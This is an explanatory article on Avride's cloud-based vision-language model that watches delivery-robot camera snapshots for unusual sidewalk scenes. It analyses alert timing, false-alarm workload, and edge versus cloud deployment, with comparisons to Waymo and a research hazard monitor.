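A robot that can send its camera images to the cloud can use a model too large to run on board. Avride uses a VLM in the cloud to monitor its delivery robots on city sidewalks, while each robot's own computer does the driving. *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), written by the company's head of autonomous delivery, describes the system.

Avride has hundreds of these robots on the streets every day. Their onboard software detects cyclists, children, wheelchairs and emergency vehicles, and handles ordinary traffic without help. The cloud model is for scenes whose meaning depends on the whole picture. A police officer on the sidewalk may be walking home or guarding a crime scene, for example, and fresh cement can look like ordinary sidewalk. The monitor works in three steps:

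1. Every few seconds, the robot takes a snapshot with its cameras, blurs faces and license plates, and sends the result to the cloud.
2. The VLM describes the scene and checks it against a detailed prompt that defines the situations to look for. It tags any that it finds.
3. A critical tag alerts a remote assistant, who can open the live video and step in.

The VLM never steers the robot because, Nefedov explains, steering from the cloud would make the robot's safety depend on the delay and the connection. Avride keeps testing new models for the job, and Nefedov doesn't name the current one. He describes prompting but no fine-tuning, so the monitor appears to be zero-shot. He also calls the models "heavy", so this design uses a large model that can run slowly rather than a small or distilled one.

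Delivery robots do encounter the kind of scene Avride has in mind. In June 2026, a robot from another company, DoorDash, rolled into an armed police operation in Arizona, as Prada reported in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (2026). According to La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí!*, police ordered the robot to turn around, but it stayed put until a technician took it away in a truck. DoorDash said the robot had behaved as intended by stopping and waiting. The newspaper also mentions a robot that entered a marked crime scene in Los Angeles in 2022. Stopping is usually a good fallback for a slow robot, but not during a police operation. An earlier alert might have let a person reroute the robot.

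### What a five-second interval allows

Nefedov refers to the image stream as a "5-second" pipeline. The product page, Avride's *delivery robot*, gives a top speed of 8 km/h, or 2.2 m/s, so a robot can travel 11 m between snapshots. Whether an alert comes in time depends mostly on how far away the problem is when it comes into view. Suppose the robot moves at speed $v$, takes a snapshot every $T$ seconds and first has a clear view of the problem from a distance $d$. If the alert takes another $L$ seconds, the chance that it arrives before the robot does is

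$$P = \frac{d/v - L}{T}$$

with $P$ limited to values between 0 and 1.

For wet cement that becomes recognizable from 5 m away, and an assumed delay of 1.5 s, this gives

$$P = \frac{2.25 - 1.5}{5} = 0.15$$

so the robot would usually be in the cement before anyone heard about it. A police cordon that is visible from 40 m is much easier. Even with the worst timing, the alert arrives after 6.5 s, when the robot still has about 26 m to go. That leaves the assistant 11.5 s, which is less than the 20 s or more that operators are expected to need to take over a vessel, although stopping a sidewalk robot is a simpler job.

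This delay is easier to tolerate because Avride's robots in most cases stop and wait if someone approaches or interferes with them, according to a company statement to Fox News' *MAN VS MACHINE*. A police officer who steps in front of one can probably hold it there until an assistant responds. Nefedov doesn't describe any rule that slows the robot while an alert is waiting, whereas AESOP's planner tends to slow its robot in that situation. Such a rule would give the assistant more time, but every false alarm would delay a delivery.

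Some dangers develop too quickly for this design. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) describes one in Estonia, where a delivery robot entered traffic and caused a bus collision that injured nine people. Avride leaves such dangers to the onboard system, which uses lidar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors.

The same division of work lets the robot keep avoiding people and obeying traffic lights when the connection drops, so it loses only the extra check. But an assistant who receives no alerts can't tell whether the street is quiet or the connection is broken, unless the system also reports missing snapshots. Semantic Lookout, the harbor boat's monitor, used a more cautious design in which the boat held its position when an answer failed to arrive.

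### Situations the prompt doesn't name

The VLM checks for the situations that Avride lists in the prompt. A scene that fits none of them may produce no alert, even if the model describes it correctly. FORTRESS had a similar weakness, since it treated any place that didn't resemble a listed danger as safe. Broad wording helps in both cases. For example, "active emergency scene" would cover a fire, an arrest and a person who has collapsed, but it might not cover a power line lying across the sidewalk.

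The obvious remedy, adding "or anything else unusual" to the prompt, could produce a large number of alarms, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues asked a small VLM such an open question. A large cloud model would probably be more selective, but city sidewalks have many harmless oddities that it could still report.

Comparing new snapshots with past ones, as AESOP does, might work better. Robots that travel the same streets every day would soon collect many normal snapshots, and a new snapshot unlike any of them could go to the VLM with a more open-ended question. This would detect some problems that nobody had named in advance. It would also raise more false alarms whenever Avride moved into a new neighborhood, because AESOP's image embeddings did badly on unfamiliar roads.

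### What would make this evidence

All of this comes from Avride's own account of its product. The company evidently considers the monitor useful enough to run on working robots, but it hasn't published how many situations the monitor misses, how often it raises a false alarm or how much work it creates for the assistants. Without those figures, readers can't judge how well it works.

Nefedov calls the pipeline "exceptionally accurate" at spotting unusual situations. That impression comes from Avride's earlier use of it as a filter to pick out rare scenes, such as encounters with animals, to save as training data. Engineers using such a filter will notice if it keeps many ordinary images, but they don't see the images it discards, so they could easily believe it was accurate even if it missed half of the rare scenes.

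His one illustrated example has a similar limitation. The VLM correctly flagged a scene in which first responders were moving a gurney, and the system brought in an assistant. But the robot had already given way by itself, so the outcome would probably have been the same without the VLM.

Five figures would make it possible to judge the monitor:

- the TPR for each kind of situation, including some that the prompt doesn't name
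- the number of false alerts per robot per hour
- the time from when a situation comes into view until an assistant acts
- the number of alerts each assistant handles, and the share that lead to an intervention
- how often robots enter places they should avoid, with the alerts switched on and with the VLM running silently

The first is the hardest to measure. Suppose one snapshot in 10,000 shows a situation that matters, and the VLM misses a fifth of these. People would have to look through about 50,000 unflagged snapshots to find one miss. Testing the VLM on staged scenes would take less work, and Avride could also check whether the VLM had flagged incidents known from other sources, such as complaints.

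The workload is easier to estimate. With $N$ robots that each send $n$ snapshots an hour, and a time $t$ (in hours) to deal with each false alert, the number of assistants occupied by false alerts is

$$A = N \times n \times \text{FPR} \times t$$

Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that Ohio State University has 125 Avride robots, which typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day. If all 125 were out at once and each sent a snapshot every five seconds, the VLM would check 90,000 snapshots an hour. A false positive rate of 1% would then produce 900 false alerts an hour. If an assistant spent 30 seconds on each alert, which is only a guess, those alerts would keep 7.5 assistants busy. A rate of 0.1% would occupy less than one.

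Avride could reduce these numbers by merging repeated alerts about the same scene. But Avride promises on its product page that the robots need no continuous oversight, which is realistic only if false alerts are very rare. An assistant who dismisses hundreds of false alerts a day may also dismiss a real one.

### A nearby server saves little time

A company that wants faster answers can run the model closer to the robot, at the "edge". This can mean a server near the mobile network's antennas or the robot's own computer. In *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026) tested a server near the antennas with a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They measured the time from capturing a camera frame to receiving the written answer.

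The same 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model took 1.69 s in the cloud and 1.60 s on the nearby server. The 0.09 s difference is about 5%, and an Avride robot would travel 0.19 m in that time. This delay hardly matters for a monitor that takes one snapshot every five seconds.

The gain was small because generating the answer took at least 1.36 s, more than 85% of the total time on the nearby server. Everything else, including the network, took at most 0.24 s, so moving the server even closer could not save more than that. Shorter answers would help more. Ahmad and colleagues allowed up to 50 tokens per answer, but a monitor like Avride's could first return a tag of a few tokens and write the description afterwards.

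The two set-ups differed in more than location. Ahmad and colleagues stored the nearby model's weights in NF4, a four-bit format, so that it would run on a single modest graphics processor. The cloud service ran on different hardware, which may account for some or all of the 5%. NF4 had badly degraded Runwal and colleagues' driving monitor, but here the nearby model was slightly more accurate than the one in the cloud, so the harm from this format evidently depends on the model and the task.

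Switching to a smaller model reduced response time much more than moving to a closer server. Qwen2-VL-2B answered in less than half the time of the cloud model. But it scored 28% on Robo2VLM, the robot questions that Ni and colleagues also used, compared with 41% for Llama. It scored 77% on 200 questions about scenes in the laboratory. It was competitive at detecting people and following instructions, but weaker on spatial relations and social navigation.

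Telling a crime scene from an officer on the way home is probably more like the second group of tasks. If so, a small model would be less accurate where Avride most needs accuracy, and its speed would help little because Avride has time to spare. None of the questions tested anomaly detection, though, so this is a guess.

### Moving the monitor onto the robot

Avride eventually wants to run the VLM on the robot itself, once models are more compact and onboard computers more powerful. Its 2024 robots carry an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, according to Domus' *Soon in Austin, Texas, small shipments will be delivered by these robots* (2024). AESOP's quadrotor carried a computer from the same family.

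One model that fits on such a computer is Cosmos Reason 2B, a small NVIDIA model whose compressed weights take up about 5 GB. Hugging Face's tutorial *Deploying Open Source Vision Language Models (VLM) on Jetson* (2026) shows how to install it.

| Computer | Tokens the model can handle at once |
|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Thor | 8,192 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 8,192 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 256 |

The limit includes the prompt, the image and the answer. A list of situations as detailed as Avride's would fit easily on the two larger computers but hardly on the smallest. One reader who tried the model on an 8 GB Orin commented that images need at least 1,024 tokens, and that the model then left no memory for the robot's other software.

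The tutorial doesn't give response times. For Orin, it recommends answers of 100 to 150 tokens and at least 60 camera frames between queries, or at most one query every two seconds at 30 frames a second. Speed is therefore a constraint as well as memory. At the speed Iqbal measured on a busy AGX Orin, a model could generate about 30 tokens in five seconds, enough for a tag but not for an explanation.

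At least one competitor, the delivery-robot company Ottonomy, claims to run VLMs on its robots already. The robots use a chip that supports models of up to 34 billion parameters, according to a press release carried in Robotics 24/7's *Ottonomy Contextual AI 2.0 runs edge VLMs on Amberella N1 SoCs*. That figure is the chip's capacity, and a model of that size could still be too slow to be useful.

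### A hazard monitor with an "edge" label

*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports some of the figures missing from Avride's account, though for a much simpler system. A small indoor robot takes a picture every five seconds. One model writes a caption, a second program marks the most prominent regions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo classifies the scene as hazardous, as a conflict (such as a blocked path) or as clear. Depending on the classification, the robot reports the problem, avoids it or carries on.

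This robot's early verdicts arrived too late, after an average delay of 20 s. In a later round of 125 trials, the average fell to 6.0 s, with a range of 2.5 to 25.2 s. The researchers attribute the improvement to moving the captioning and the language model from the robot's Raspberry Pi to external services. They call the architecture "edge-ai", but the result favors moving work off a weak onboard computer.

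They report that 114 of the 125 verdicts were correct, or 91.2%. A separate test on 196 images gives a more useful breakdown:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 82 | 15 | 97 |
| Normal | 20 | 79 | 99 |

The TPR is 0.85, the FPR is 0.20 and the balanced accuracy is 0.82. Real hazards would probably be harder to detect, because the test used large printed pictures of things such as bags and hazard signs, and the pictures filled most of the camera's view. The system searched the captions for words from a fixed list, such as "firearm" and "obstruction", so it too can miss situations that the list doesn't name.

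An FPR of 0.20 would be far too high for a fleet. On the same assumptions as before, the 125 robots at Ohio State would produce 18,000 false alerts an hour, enough to occupy 150 assistants, which is more than one per robot.

Thirty people answered a survey about how the robot made them feel, and 73% agreed that anomaly detection helped them feel safer. That matters for public acceptance, but people can feel safer around a monitor that misses 15% of anomalies. The paper's summary mentions the survey next to the figure of 91.2%, which wrongly suggests that the participants confirmed that figure.

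### A language component inside a driverless car

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a VLM to inform the driving itself. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower "Driving VLM" for rare and complex scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo trained the VLM using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on its own driving data and tasks, so it isn't a zero-shot monitor.

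Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, but the VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Avride would alert a person in the same situation. Waymo calls such signals "hints" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and adds that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. Small VLMs also estimated distance poorly in the tests on ground robots. In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard system checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws.

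Waymo also relies on distillation. Its teacher models are too big to run in a car, so it trains smaller students to do the same tasks, including driving. The onboard student has the same general structure as the large model. Waymo says distillation retains the large models' "superior performance", but it doesn't publish scores for a teacher and its student, either overall or on rare scenes such as the burning vehicle. It reports more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but that figure is for the complete system, including lidar, radar and path checks, so it doesn't show how much the VLM contributes.
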